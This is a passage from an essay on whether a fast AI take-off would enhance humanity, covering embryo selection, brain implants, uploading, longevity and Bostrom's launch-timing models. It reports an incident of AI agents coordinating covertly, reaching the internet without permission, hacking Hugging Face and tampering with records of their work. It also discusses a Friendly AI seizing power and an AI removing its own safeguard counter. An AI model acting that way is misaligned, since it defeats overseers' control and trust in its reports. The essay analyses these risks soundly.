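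The main technical obstacle is making human eggs and sperm from stem cells. Forecasters cited on the EA Forum expect the first birth from such cells in the 2030s. Iterated selection would need the technique to work reliably many times in a row, and Gwern guesses that the first optimised embryos would cost between $1 million and $100 million. The children might be only distantly related to the couple raising them, because the method needs many donors to avoid inbreeding. In surveys, 13 to 28 per cent of people approved of embryo selection for intelligence, though Shulman and Bostrom noted that IVF was about as unpopular before the first IVF baby was born in 1978.

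Editing would change an embryo's DNA directly. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV, and a court later sent him to prison. Intelligence is a much harder target because so many genetic variants affect it. Gwern, in *Embryo editing*, estimates that changing one of the most influential known variants, without first checking which version the embryo has, would add a quarter of an IQ point on average. A gain of 15 points would take sixty such edits, and laboratories can safely make only a few at a time. They would also have to know which variants cause higher intelligence, since many of those linked to it merely sit near the ones that do.

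The largest claims come from imagining all the edits made at once. Nautilus' *Super Intelligent Humans Are Coming* estimates that perhaps 10,000 variants affect intelligence, and that about 100 extra favourable ones raise IQ by 15 points. If an average person has half of the favourable versions, someone with all of them would have 5,000 more, or 750 extra IQ points. The figure has no real meaning because IQ only ranks people against one another and nobody has come close to such a score. But existing human genes may leave a lot of room for improvement, if their effects keep adding up when thousands are changed together.

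Whatever the technique, the slowest step is waiting for the children to grow up. A child from an embryo selected in 2027 would be 20 in 2047. Over a million babies a year are born through IVF, less than 1 per cent of the world's roughly 130 million births. Even if every future child came from an enhanced embryo, it would take about 60 years for their number to match the present world population. Shulman and Bostrom predicted in the abstract of their paper, quoted in MIRI's *New Paper* (2013), that selection alone would probably not have drastic effects within 50 years.

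### Drugs and gene therapy for adults

Drugs could reach people who are already alive, but the known ones do little for intelligence. Caffeine, modafinil and Ritalin help with alertness or concentration. *SRG 4*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, reports that Gwern would not be surprised if the supplement creatine added 3 IQ points. Average IQ scores rose by about 3 points a decade for much of the twentieth century without any enhancement technology. Researchers still disagree about the causes, which may include better nutrition, less lead and smaller families. Three decades of that rise would add about 9 points, which is the most Gwern thinks could be gained by choosing among ten embryos.

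In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei argues that many more such drugs probably exist and that AI could help find them. Amodei, who runs Anthropic and once worked in neuroscience, also thinks it is probably possible to improve cognitive functions across the board. He does not estimate by how much.

Gene therapy delivers new genetic instructions to cells already in the body, usually inside a harmless virus or a tiny particle of fat. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with a life-threatening metabolic disorder using a gene-editing therapy they had developed for his particular mutation in about six months. The therapy corrected a fault in his liver. The brain is harder to reach, and many of the genes that affect intelligence probably act while the brain is forming, so changing them in a forty-year-old might achieve very little.

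Enhancements can also have side effects, as the best-known example in animals shows. In 1999 the neuroscientist Joe Tsien and his colleagues gave mice extra copies of the gene for NR2B, part of a receptor that brain cells use in learning. The mice learned better, but they were also more sensitive to pain, as Pearce points out in *The Biointelligence Explosion*. Someone with the same change might add a second one to dull pain, and then need a third for the second's side effects. Pearce expects software to help people manage these combinations.

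Pearce sees almost no limit to how much adults could eventually change themselves. He describes people growing new brain cells from stem cells and reshaping their skulls to make room for larger brains. The slowest step would be finding out whether such changes are safe. He writes that trials in a species that lives as long as ours would take decades, and that the results would be hard to interpret because people other than identical twins differ genetically.

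### Brain–computer interfaces

An implanted brain–computer interface records signals from brain cells and turns them into commands. Neuralink, co-founded by Elon Musk, uses a surgical robot to insert flexible threads carrying electrodes into the brain. When a paralysed person tries to move a hand, the electrodes pick up the brain activity and software translates it into cursor movements. The system does not restore bodily movement, sensation or natural speech.

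Pringle (2024), in *Elon Musk reveals his Neuralink implanted its first-ever brain chip*, reported Neuralink's first human implant in January 2024. A year later, three people had implants and Musk planned 20 to 30 more for 2025, according to Fortune's *Musk says Neuralink implanted third patient with brain device* (2025). The total was 21 in January 2026, slightly short of his plan, and had passed 30 by late November. US regulators then approved the company's first pivotal trial, which a company needs before it can ask to sell a device. The approval covers only the trial, as Silverman notes in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*.

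The field is still small. BCI Intel's *BCI implant count* (2026) estimates that about 100 people had received brain-computer interface (BCI) implants in research programmes by March 2026. Neurotech Reports' *BCI Competitors Race to Rack Up Human Participants* (2025) described Neuralink as far behind some earlier companies, although it attracted the most money and attention.

Neuralink's first twelve participants had used their implants for more than 15,000 hours over a combined 2,000 days, or about seven and a half hours a day, according to heise online's *Twelve people have now been implanted with Musk's Neuralink*. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that participants have typed 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements, and that the company is aiming for 140, close to the speed of conversation. University teams have gone faster by decoding attempted speech.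 In 2023, a team at Stanford reached 62 words a minute and one at the University of California, San Francisco, reached 78, each with a single paralysed participant.

These speeds are a great help to someone who cannot speak or move, but an ordinary typist writes about 40 words a minute and most people talk at around 150. The implants are therefore approaching what healthy people can already do without surgery. Even an implant that let someone write at 1,000 words a minute would not improve the ideas they had to write down.

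*The Merge*, Vance's profile of Neuralink's first recipient, Noland Arbaugh, describes Musk's belief that the implant points towards a future in which humans and machines become one. Bostrom argued in 2014 that brain-computer interfaces were unlikely to produce superintelligence, because surgery is risky, the eyes already carry information into the brain very quickly, and the brain's own processing is probably the bottleneck. He also doubted that people could download knowledge directly from one brain to another, because each brain represents ideas in its own way.

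Bostrom's argument is strong against implants that only move information in and out of the brain, but weaker against an implant that did some of the brain's work, such as holding more items in working memory. Nobody has shown an implant that does this for healthy people. Building one would require knowing how a particular brain stores what it is thinking about, and being able to both read and write that information.

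The hardware may also have to change. Every thread pushed into the brain displaces tissue, which makes it hard to keep adding more. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) describes a possible alternative, in which neurons grown outside the body would lie on the surface of the brain and grow connections into it. Electrodes or a camera would read their activity, and light would send signals back. The patent doesn't show that this works in a person. Merge Labs, which Sam Altman co-founded, announced in January 2026 that it would try to reach neurons with molecules and ultrasound, without putting implants into brain tissue. It presented this as long-term research.

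Testing is the slowest step at present. AiSeek's *Neuralink gains FDA approval for first pivotal brain‑computer implant trial* (2026) reports that Neuralink's new trial will follow participants for 24 months after surgery. Regulators first allowed the company to test its implant in people in May 2023, so more than five and a half years will have passed before the first participant completes the trial. Healthy volunteers would probably need stronger evidence of safety, because they have much more to lose than someone who cannot move.

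### Brain emulation and uploading

Uploading would begin with a scan detailed enough to show how every relevant part of a brain is connected. A computer would then simulate those parts together as a working mind. Present scanning methods destroy the brain. Researchers cut preserved tissue into very thin slices, photograph the slices with electron microscopes and use AI to trace each cell from one slice to the next. A gradual version would replace a living brain's cells with artificial ones, one at a time.

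Running a mind on a computer offers the largest potential gain of any route. Faster hardware could make the mind think a thousand times faster, and its owner could back it up, copy it or change it directly. The result might not be the same person, though. Pearce doubts it would be anyone at all, because he thinks digital computers cannot be conscious.

Researchers have mapped the complete wiring of only very small brains.

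| Nervous system | Neurons | State of the map |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | Complete in 1986 |
| Adult fruit fly | About 140,000 | Whole brain published in 2024, with over 50 million connections |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre of cortex published in 2025, with about 500 million connections |
| Human | About 86 billion | Small fragments only |

The mouse sample was about the size of a grain of sand, and its images took up 1.6 million gigabytes. A human brain has more than a million times the sample's volume. The number of neurons in the largest complete brain map grew about 460-fold between 1986 and 2024, doubling every 4.3 years on average. At that rate, the first complete map of a human brain would come a little after 2100. AI has already made tracing much faster, so the real date could be far earlier, but two data points are too few to estimate how much earlier.

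A wiring map is also not enough to emulate a brain. It shows which cells connect, but not fully how strongly they affect one another or how those effects change as the animal learns. Decades after biologists had mapped the roundworm's nervous system, nobody could turn the map into a simulation that behaved like a living worm in every respect. Researchers have had more success with the fly. In 2024 they built a simple model of its brain from the wiring and correctly predicted which neurons would respond to sugar and set off feeding. But the model was far from a full emulation, because it treated neurons as nearly identical and could not learn.

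Amodei thinks uploading is almost certainly possible in principle, but that technical and social obstacles will probably keep it out of reach for at least five to ten years after very powerful AI arrives.

### Longer healthy life

Ageing is the gradual build-up of damage and disorder in the body's cells and tissues. A treatment that slowed or repaired this damage would delay many diseases at once, whereas curing cancer alone would leave most patients to die of something else a few years later.

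Amodei predicts that AI could double the human lifespan to about 150. He notes that average life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to 75, so a second doubling would be "on trend". But that increase came mostly from preventing early deaths. Slowing ageing would take different methods, as Amodei acknowledges, so the earlier trend is weak evidence about whether they will work.

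His evidence from animals is better. Some drugs have lengthened the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50 per cent, and some turtles live for 200 years, so a long life is biologically possible for a vertebrate. The same percentage increase in humans would raise the maximum from about 120 years to between 150 and 180. But these effects are often smaller in longer-lived animals, and no drug has yet been shown to extend the maximum human lifespan.

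The slowest step is waiting to see who lives longer. A trial that gave a drug to healthy fifty-year-olds would need a century to confirm that some of them reached 150. Researchers could shorten the wait with a *biomarker*, such as a blood test that measured how fast a person was ageing. Amodei thinks a reliable biomarker may be the most important thing missing. It would have to track ageing itself, because a drug could improve the test results without extending anyone's life.

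If treatments kept arriving fast enough, people might not have to wait for a complete cure. A 70-year-old who gained ten years from the first treatment would still be alive for the second. Amodei calls this "escape velocity" and says there is no guarantee that biology allows it.

### The dispute over speed

In a mailing list message, Yudkowsky (1998) called intelligence enhancement a "Slow Horizon". A self-improving AI has a one-step cycle, but human enhancement has a two-step cycle in which people improve the technology and the technology then improves people. Yudkowsky had written guides to enhancing intelligence through brain surgery, but he thought the methods needed years of lead time and had to begin in infancy to be truly effective. He wrote that a few enhanced specialists might help to write the last lines of an AI's code, but that the singularity itself would come from AI.

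In 2012, Pearce expected people to drive the process themselves through a *biointelligence explosion*. People would use genetic tools to become more intelligent, then use their new abilities to design better tools and improve themselves again. Specialised AI would test each change in simulation before anyone tried it. Each successor in this intelligence explosion would be human, and often the same person after further enhancement.

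Pearce's essay gives two very different timetables. Its forecast of "hundreds and perhaps thousands of years" covers only genetic changes that parents pass to their children. If each round takes 25 years, ten rounds take 250, so centuries are a reasonable estimate. He expected adults editing their own genes to progress much faster, with growth that starts almost unnoticeably and becomes explosive later this century. That second forecast is hard to reconcile with his point that proper trials would take decades. Pearce answered that individuals would experiment on themselves without waiting for permission, and he accepted that accidents were likely. Skipping the trials would save time, but people who did so would often not know which changes had worked.

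Kurzweil has the shortest timetable for people as a whole. In 2024 he repeated his forecast that humans will merge with machines by 2045. About a hundred people have experimental interfaces that mainly help them communicate or control devices. For his forecast to come true, implants would have to become far more capable and far more common within 19 years.

Amodei has made the most detailed argument that AI could close the gap. He imagines AI more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, with millions of copies working at ten to a hundred times human speed. They would do a biologist's whole job, from choosing experiments to running them with robots or human assistants. He predicts they would fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years.

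The estimate assumes that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or method, accounts for more than half of progress in biology. Amodei gives three signs that these discoveries are held back by a shortage of talent rather than money or equipment. The same few scientists often make several of them, many began as projects with little funding, and many could have been made much earlier. Scientists had known about CRISPR, a natural part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. Most such discoveries don't depend on one another, so many teams could work on them in parallel.

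Amodei limits his central estimate to a tenfold speed-up in biology because some delays don't shrink when researchers are cleverer. Cells divide and animals age at their own pace, some experiments have to wait for the results of others, and living systems are too complicated to work out by reasoning alone. He is open to the idea of a thousand years of progress in five to ten years, but "very skeptical" of a hundred years in one. At his central estimate, a one-year take-off would bring about ten years of progress in biology, roughly the time between the first demonstrations of CRISPR as an editing tool, in 2012, and the first approved treatment based on it, in 2023.

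Amodei expects clinical trials to be less of an obstacle than they seem. Trials are often large and slow because the drugs barely work, and it takes thousands of patients to detect a small benefit. Regulators approved Covid vaccines within about nine months, and he thinks a very effective drug could get through testing in about a year. This argument works well for cures, because it is easy to see whether patients get better. It is weaker for enhancement, because harm to a healthy person might take decades to appear, however large the benefits.

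A commenter quoted in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* objected that Amodei gives no reason for AI to stop near the level of the best humans. Amodei had already answered in a footnote that AI will probably keep improving, but that other limits will matter more and more as it does. Both could be right. A superintelligence might invent ways to avoid experiments that Amodei considers unavoidable, such as an accurate simulation of a human cell, but it would first need measurements from real cells to check the simulation.

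Evidence since 2024 doesn't settle the matter, because Amodei's five to ten years begin only when AI reaches the level he describes in biology as well as in mathematics and programming. So far, the evidence suggests that AI speeds up invention more than testing. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose both the biological target and the molecule for rentosertib, a drug for a fatal lung disease. It had a candidate by early 2021, after about 18 months, but the first trial to look for signs of benefit, with 71 patients, didn't appear in a journal until 2025. The results were encouraging, but larger trials still have to confirm them. The baby treated in Philadelphia shows that testing can be very quick when the patient is in immediate danger and the treatment is for one person, but neither condition would hold for an enhancement given to billions of healthy people.

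### Reaching eight billion people

Even a perfect treatment has to reach people. Suppose surgeons gave a safe, enhancing brain implant to 10,000 people in its first year and doubled the number of operations every year after that.

| Year | Implants that year | People with implants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 5 | 160,000 | 310,000 |
| 10 | 5.1 million | 10.2 million |
| 15 | 164 million | 328 million |
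| 19 | 2.6 billion | 5.2 billion |
| 20 | 5.2 billion | 10.5 billion |

The total number of people with implants would pass eight billion during the twentieth year. Hardly anyone would notice for the first ten years, since only about one person in 800 would have an implant. Most people would get theirs in the last two years.

Both assumptions are generous. The Debrief's *Neuralink reaches 21 patients* quotes the head of a rival company, who took Musk's promise of "high-volume" production to mean hundreds of implants a year, moving towards the low thousands. At a London hospital that is one of the busiest sites so far, seven people had surgery between October and December 2025, according to UCLH BRC's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial*. About 360 hospitals working at that pace could do 10,000 a year. The closest precedent is deep brain stimulators, which treat Parkinson's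 disease and tremor. American regulators first approved them in 1997, and BCI Intel puts the number implanted at a little over 200,000. That averages about 7,000 a year over nearly three decades, and the number did not come close to doubling every year.

If 10,000 people had implants at the start, reaching everyone would take about ten years if that number quadrupled every year, or six if it grew tenfold. Superintelligent machines might build millions of surgical robots, which would remove the shortage of surgeons, but patients would still need time to decide whether they wanted the operation and to recover from it.

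Suppose the first 10,000 people had their implants on the day a one-year take-off began. If the number doubled every year, 20,000 people would have them when the take-off ended, or one person in 400,000. To reach everyone within the year, the number would have to double about every 19 days. If the programme had instead started ten years before the take-off, the total would rise from 10 million to 20 million during the take-off year, and more than 99 per cent of humanity would still have no implant.

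A pill or an injection could spread much faster than an operation. In perhaps the fastest medical roll-out in history, more than five billion people received a Covid vaccine within about two years of the first approvals. That is still twice as long as a one-year take-off, and the roll-out began with a finished vaccine, factories that could be adapted to make it, and a disease that almost everyone feared. No comparable drug for intelligence or lifespan exists. Unless one existed when a fast take-off began, nearly everyone would have the same abilities at the end of the take-off as at the start. Any uplift would have to come later, if whoever then controlled the machines was willing to provide it.

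## Whether a fast take-off would lead to an uplift

People who expect a fast take-off to raise humanity seldom set out the steps between the two. The argument needs five premises:

1. The take-off produces AI that can devise safe ways to raise people's capacities.
2. That AI, or whoever controls it, wants people to rise.
3. The offer reaches everyone.
4. Machines or people do the physical work of making and delivering the treatments.
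5. Most people accept.

If all five are true, humanity rises, though perhaps years after the take-off has ended.

### Devising the means

Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. They estimate that each year human research effort grows by about 4 per cent, while AI research labour grows about 25-fold because AI gets cheaper to run and companies keep buying hardware. Once AI does as much research as people do, total research effort will grow far faster than it ever has. They think a 10,000-fold rise over a decade would be enough for the century of progress, even allowing for slow experiments, and they expect a rise of at least ten billion-fold.

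One objection to expecting an uplift is that slow experiments hold medicine back, as Amodei concedes. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that even if medicine made no progress at all, mathematics, computer science and other fast fields could supply a century's worth of progress. That supports their forecast, but the uplift needs progress in medicine in particular. They answer the objection better when they argue that AI researchers could re-use existing data, simulate how a drug moves through the body, and spend the equivalent of millions of years of work designing the most informative experiments.

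Chan and colleagues are more cautious. They accept that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulation all take time. Yudkowsky (2001) wrote in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* that an AI able to crack protein folding, the problem of working out a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, could have nanotechnology as soon as laboratories had made the proteins it ordered. DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved this problem in 2020, but no such nanotechnology has followed, which supports Chan and colleagues' caution.

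Still, this premise is probably the most plausible of the five if it has no deadline, because a superintelligence that failed to slow human ageing in its first year could keep trying.

### Wanting people to rise

A superintelligence could be able to help humanity without having any reason to do so. In 2001 Yudkowsky hoped to solve this by building a *Friendly AI*, with goals that led it to benefit people and not harm them. He called a Friendly AI that far exceeded human ability a *Transition Guide*. It would have to decide how much of humanity's future to settle and whether to take the power it could reach. Yudkowsky thought it should take that power as fast as it could. He believed that power corrupts humans because evolution rewarded those who abused it, and that a designed mind would not share that history.

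Yudkowsky guessed that the Guide would then become a *Sysop* (system operator) and run the Solar System much as an operating system runs a computer. People could do what they liked with their own share of matter, but anyone who tried to turn it into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house would get an error message. He preferred one such system to many independent ones for two reasons. If every new superintelligence founded its own community, one would eventually turn aggressor and conquer everyone without strong enough defences. And if all the defences were perfect, a cruel ruler could torture countless minds and no outsider could stop it.

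The uplift would offer everyone alive the choice to upload and receive a six-billionth share of the Solar System, or to stay on "Old Earth", either for good or while they thought it over. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to set up a Sysop only if it found that one would make things better, and he did not want programmers to write any of this into its goals.

Three years later, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) described what such an AI should aim for. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and chooses box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. His *volition*, what he would want if he knew the facts, is box B. *Coherent extrapolated volition* extends this idea to all of humanity. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, and had grown together, becoming closer to the people they wish to be. It would then act where their wishes agreed.

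Three things would limit its right to act:

- **Spread** is uncertainty about what someone would want.
- **Muddle** is self-contradiction, as in a person who would complain both with a banana and without one.
- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now.

All three should count more heavily against doing something than against preventing it. Yudkowsky thought that if our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we could not understand, this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. If humanity's wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt should "fail visibly and safely".

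This design does not guarantee an uplift. Some people say they do not want to live for centuries, and the AI would have to predict whether they would still say so after long reflection. Compulsory enhancement would probably fail, because a strong objection from 10 per cent of people can outweigh a weak and muddled preference from 60 per cent. A voluntary offer would meet less opposition, though some people object to enhancement for anyone.

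In 2004 Yudkowsky already thought that choosing a good goal for a self-modifying AI would be easier than giving it any lasting goal that did not lead it to wipe out humanity. An AI trained to make people smile, for example, might cover the Solar System with tiny smiling faces. He thought more computing power would make it easier to build a dangerous system by trial and error, but would not help anyone build a Friendly one.

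By 2022, when he wrote MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, he expected disaster from a failure of *alignment*, which means making an AI system's goals match what people intend. He thought human researchers could solve alignment with a hundred years and unlimited retries. But a serious mistake with a system strong enough to overpower humanity would leave nobody to try again, and he did not think researchers were on course to get it right the first time.

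Researchers can practise on weaker systems first, and a take-off lasting years would give them more practice than one lasting weeks. But recent practice has not been reassuring. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in 2026 in which roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to work on security tests in isolation. Instead, the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of their own work. They could have done all this without wishing anyone harm. But if developers cannot keep such agents on task, it is hard to be confident that they could give a far more capable system the goal of uplifting humanity.

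If we knew what a superintelligence was trying to achieve, we could predict the broad result without predicting the steps, as we can with a chess program. Hope and fear about the result are therefore not pointless, even if Yudkowsky was right in 2001 that we don't know what such a mind could do "because we are not ourselves transhuman". But nobody yet knows how to give a superintelligence a goal and be sure that it will keep it. This uncertainty does not make an uplift as likely as not, because an uplift is one particular outcome and most ways of getting the goal wrong would lead to a different one.

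If people stay in control, their motives would matter instead. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that today even dictators depend on soldiers and officials, who can desert them. A ruler with loyal robots and AI administrators would not have this problem. Such a ruler would also have less selfish reason to keep the population healthy and capable, and might not want potential rivals to become more intelligent.

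On the other hand, generosity would cost a ruler little. If the economy grew a thousandfold, a ruler could match the entire output of today's world by spending a tenth of 1 per cent of the new economy on everyone else. That might persuade an indifferent ruler to share, but not one who feared an uplifted population.

### Reaching everyone

In 2001 Yudkowsky dismissed the fear that the singularity would benefit only the rich, writing that a superintelligent Friendly AI with nanotechnology would not care "how many green pieces of paper you own". That is a reasonable answer if nobody owns the AI and it can make treatments for almost nothing, but if a company or a government owns it, the owner decides who gets the treatments.

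MacAskill and Moorhouse think an intelligence explosion could bring "radical shared abundance", with thousands of AI and robot assistants for each person who wanted them, but do not think this is guaranteed. If machines did most of the work, most income would go to people who owned machines and land, and others would find it increasingly hard to catch up by working.

A fast take-off would also widen the gap between the leading developer and everyone else. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* explains that a laboratory one year behind stays about one year behind when progress is steady, but can end up many years behind in capability when progress speeds up sharply. Chan and colleagues say the spread of technology could help preserve checks on power, and cite an estimate that open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by four months. If progress became ten times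 as fast and copying still took four months, that gap would equal more than three years of progress at today's pace. Chan and colleagues also warn that courts, rival companies and other countries can restrain an actor only if it cannot vastly out-think them.

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest making agreements before anyone knows who will reach superintelligence first, because the winner would no longer have a reason to make them. The United States and China could each promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it got there first. Both should prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of future power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of having everything.

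The winner might not have a reason to keep the promise either, since the loser would be too weak to enforce it. MacAskill and Moorhouse hope that future technology will allow binding commitments, for example by letting countries build the terms of a treaty into their automated armies in a way others can verify. Unless that technology arrives before one side wins, universal access will depend on the winner's goodwill.

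### Doing the physical work

The best support for the fourth premise is what MacAskill and Moorhouse call an *industrial explosion*, in which robots that build more robots expand all of industry, not only chip production. They think industrial output could eventually double every few years, or even every few months. If the number of robots doubled every six months, it would grow a thousandfold in five years.

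The start would be slower, because people would have to help build the first good general-purpose robots. MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025 that existing ones were about as dextrous as "an extremely drunk person". Some specialised machines are already much more dextrous, including a surgical robot that can peel a quail's egg without damaging the membrane inside.

Chan and colleagues use viruses and vaccines to explain why good technology can spread more slowly than bad. AI could speed up the design of both. Once designed, a virus spreads by copying itself, but people have to manufacture a vaccine, transport it and give it to one person at a time. Enhancements would have to reach people the way vaccines do. A fast take-off might therefore bring new dangers to everyone well before it brought new abilities to most people.

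Slow delivery alone would not prevent an uplift, even if a friendly superintelligence needed twenty years to reach everyone. But people would die waiting, and a war or a change of ruler could end the programme before it finished.

### Saying yes

Nearly everyone accepts some medicine, and people may value extra life more than others expect. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over. More than two-thirds would trade at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health, and the people making decisions for them underestimated how much they wanted to keep their time. Treatments that offered both time and health should appeal to many of these patients.

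Some people might accept a longer life but not a changed mind, and some would refuse both. Yudkowsky expected such refusals and borrowed the name "pedestrians" for people who choose to keep their human limits and twentieth-century technology. They would still have rights, and he thought it fair to leave them the Earth, which has a tiny fraction of the Solar System's mass. The species could still be uplifted if a minority refused.

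A fast take-off would make it harder to know whether people had really agreed to be enhanced. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to become extremely persuasive, and think later technology might change people's preferences directly. A government that wanted its citizens enhanced could then use these methods to make them consent. People who feared this might distrust AI advice so much that they refused a treatment that was good for them. Competition could also pressure people to agree. If employers hired only enhanced workers, people could legally refuse enhancement but would struggle to find work.

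### Whether speed helps

Some of the premises would be easier to recover from than others if they failed. If the first treatments do not work, robots are scarce or people hesitate, the uplift comes later. A superintelligence with the wrong goals, or a ruler who kept its benefits for a few, might never allow another attempt. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that AI could preserve a regime's values unchanged for an extremely long time, because its AI supporters would never waver. A fast take-off therefore helps an uplift if the important decisions turn out well, but it leaves less time to make them carefully.

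The case for speed is that people are dying now, about 170,000 a day by Bostrom's count. Yudkowsky made the same case in 2000. Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could bring medical cures forward by years or decades. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, not to Russian roulette, which a healthy person gains nothing by playing.

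His simplest calculation considers only people who are already alive. On average they have about 40 years left. If superintelligence gave everyone the yearly risk of death of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent, they could expect about 1,400 more years. Launching it immediately would then raise life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the chance that it kills everyone. The launch increases expected lifespan for any x below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to each life, the limit would fall to 33 per cent.

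Bostrom's next model allows people to wait while researchers make AI safer. The best delay, t*, is

t* = (1/s) × ln[p₀(m₀ + s) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p₀ is the chance of catastrophe if people launch now, s is the rate at which safety work reduces it, m₀ is the present yearly death rate (1/40), and m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is not to wait. The equation gives these delays:

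| Yearly cut in the risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

With a starting risk of 50 per cent, if the risk falls by only 1 per cent a year, waiting reduces it too little to be worthwhile, and if it falls by 90 per cent a year, little waiting is needed. The best delay is longest at rates in between. It also depends on how long a person has left to live. With the same starting risk and a yearly fall of 10 per cent, the average person should want to wait nine years, but someone with ten years left should want to wait only about four months.

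These calculations take most of the uplift for granted, because they assume that everyone who survives the launch receives the treatments. If survivors had only a 10 per cent chance of receiving them and otherwise lived their usual 40 years, the highest acceptable risk in the first calculation would fall from 97 to 77 per cent. If the chance were 1 per cent, it would fall to 25 per cent. Doubts about the second and third premises therefore weaken the case for haste even if the launch kills nobody.

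The calculations also leave out everyone not yet born. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic objected that the analysis assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems, and that people will quote it as support for going faster. Bostrom replied that he regards an ethics that counts only existing people as one part of a fuller view, and does not endorse it on its own. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström still reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

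Counting future generations changes the result a great deal, because humanity as a whole loses much less by waiting than its present members do. An average person faces a risk of death of about 2.5 per cent a year, while the yearly risk of extinction from causes other than AI is presumably far lower. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few per cent, and warns that selfish people who valued their own survival would accept more.

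A fast take-off would save lives, but people would lose the chance to correct mistakes. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. In that scenario, the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. They also imagine technology advancing at its usual pace while people are awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. AI advisers could help, but legislatures would still have to meet, and voters would need time to understand what had changed.

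Superintelligence could also arrive soon without arriving suddenly. Cures would arrive just as early if AI research started sooner and then moved more slowly through its most dangerous stage. Bostrom advises developers to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", reaching human-level AI quickly and then being ready to pause, perhaps for months or a few years, before scaling it up and deploying it fully. He expects safety research to progress fastest at that point, because researchers will have the real system to study. This is an argument for an early take-off, but against one that goes from human level to superintelligence without stopping.

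In 2001, although he then favoured moving quickly, Yudkowsky suggested that every self-improving program should count its own improvements. If it usually made 1,000 a day and suddenly made 50,000, it should stop improving itself and call its programmers. He admitted that this was a makeshift safeguard, since an advanced AI might remove the counter unless it understood its purpose.

A pause helps only if someone uses it well. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a laboratory whose existing systems remain dangerous while it pauses. If the risk of catastrophe were 1 per cent a month and safety research achieved nothing, a one-year pause would add about an 11 per cent chance of catastrophe. Bostrom, like Christiano, worries that a pause could end in an explosive advance. Bostrom's reason is that chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause.

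### AI first, people first or both in step

Developers could build superintelligence first and then use it to uplift people, people could uplift themselves before building it, or the two could advance together. In a fast take-off, superintelligence would almost certainly come first, because no known enhancement could reach many people in so short a time.

Even if AI comes first, its development could still be slow. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 so that the world is ready for it. Rodriguez and Cox, who interviewed project member Daniel Kokotajlo, describe the plan as roughly a decade of slower, more open development, with time to solve alignment, share the benefits and avoid concentrating power. If superintelligence would otherwise end all deaths immediately, a ten-year delay would have to lower the risk of extinction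 by about eight percentage points to save as many living people as would die because of the delay.

The Intelligence Curse objects that pausing or centralising AI would itself require a dramatic concentration of power, and recommends technical defences against catastrophe instead. An authority strong enough to stop every AI project might also be strong enough to decide who is uplifted.

Uplifting people first would remove the need to trust a machine. The forum proposal *Singularity the hard way* would start with worldwide literacy, so that more people could work on hard problems, and continue with gradual enhancement, perhaps through brain-computer interfaces. This would take centuries or even millennia. The hope is that the resulting superintelligences would be friendly to humans because they would be human, and that nobody could dominate the rest because everyone would advance at about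 the same pace.

Commenters found several weaknesses in the proposal. About 84 per cent of the world could already read, so universal literacy would add only about as many readers as 18 years of population growth. Humans have kept slaves, and one commenter asked what slave-owners two or three times as intelligent would have done. The proposal's author replied that kind people of similar ability would outnumber cruel ones. That is some protection against a lone tyrant, but cruelty was normal in slave-owning societies. Others pointed out that everyone now alive would die before the plan succeeded. They added that somebody would probably build a superintelligent machine in the meantime, and the author accepted that this was likely.

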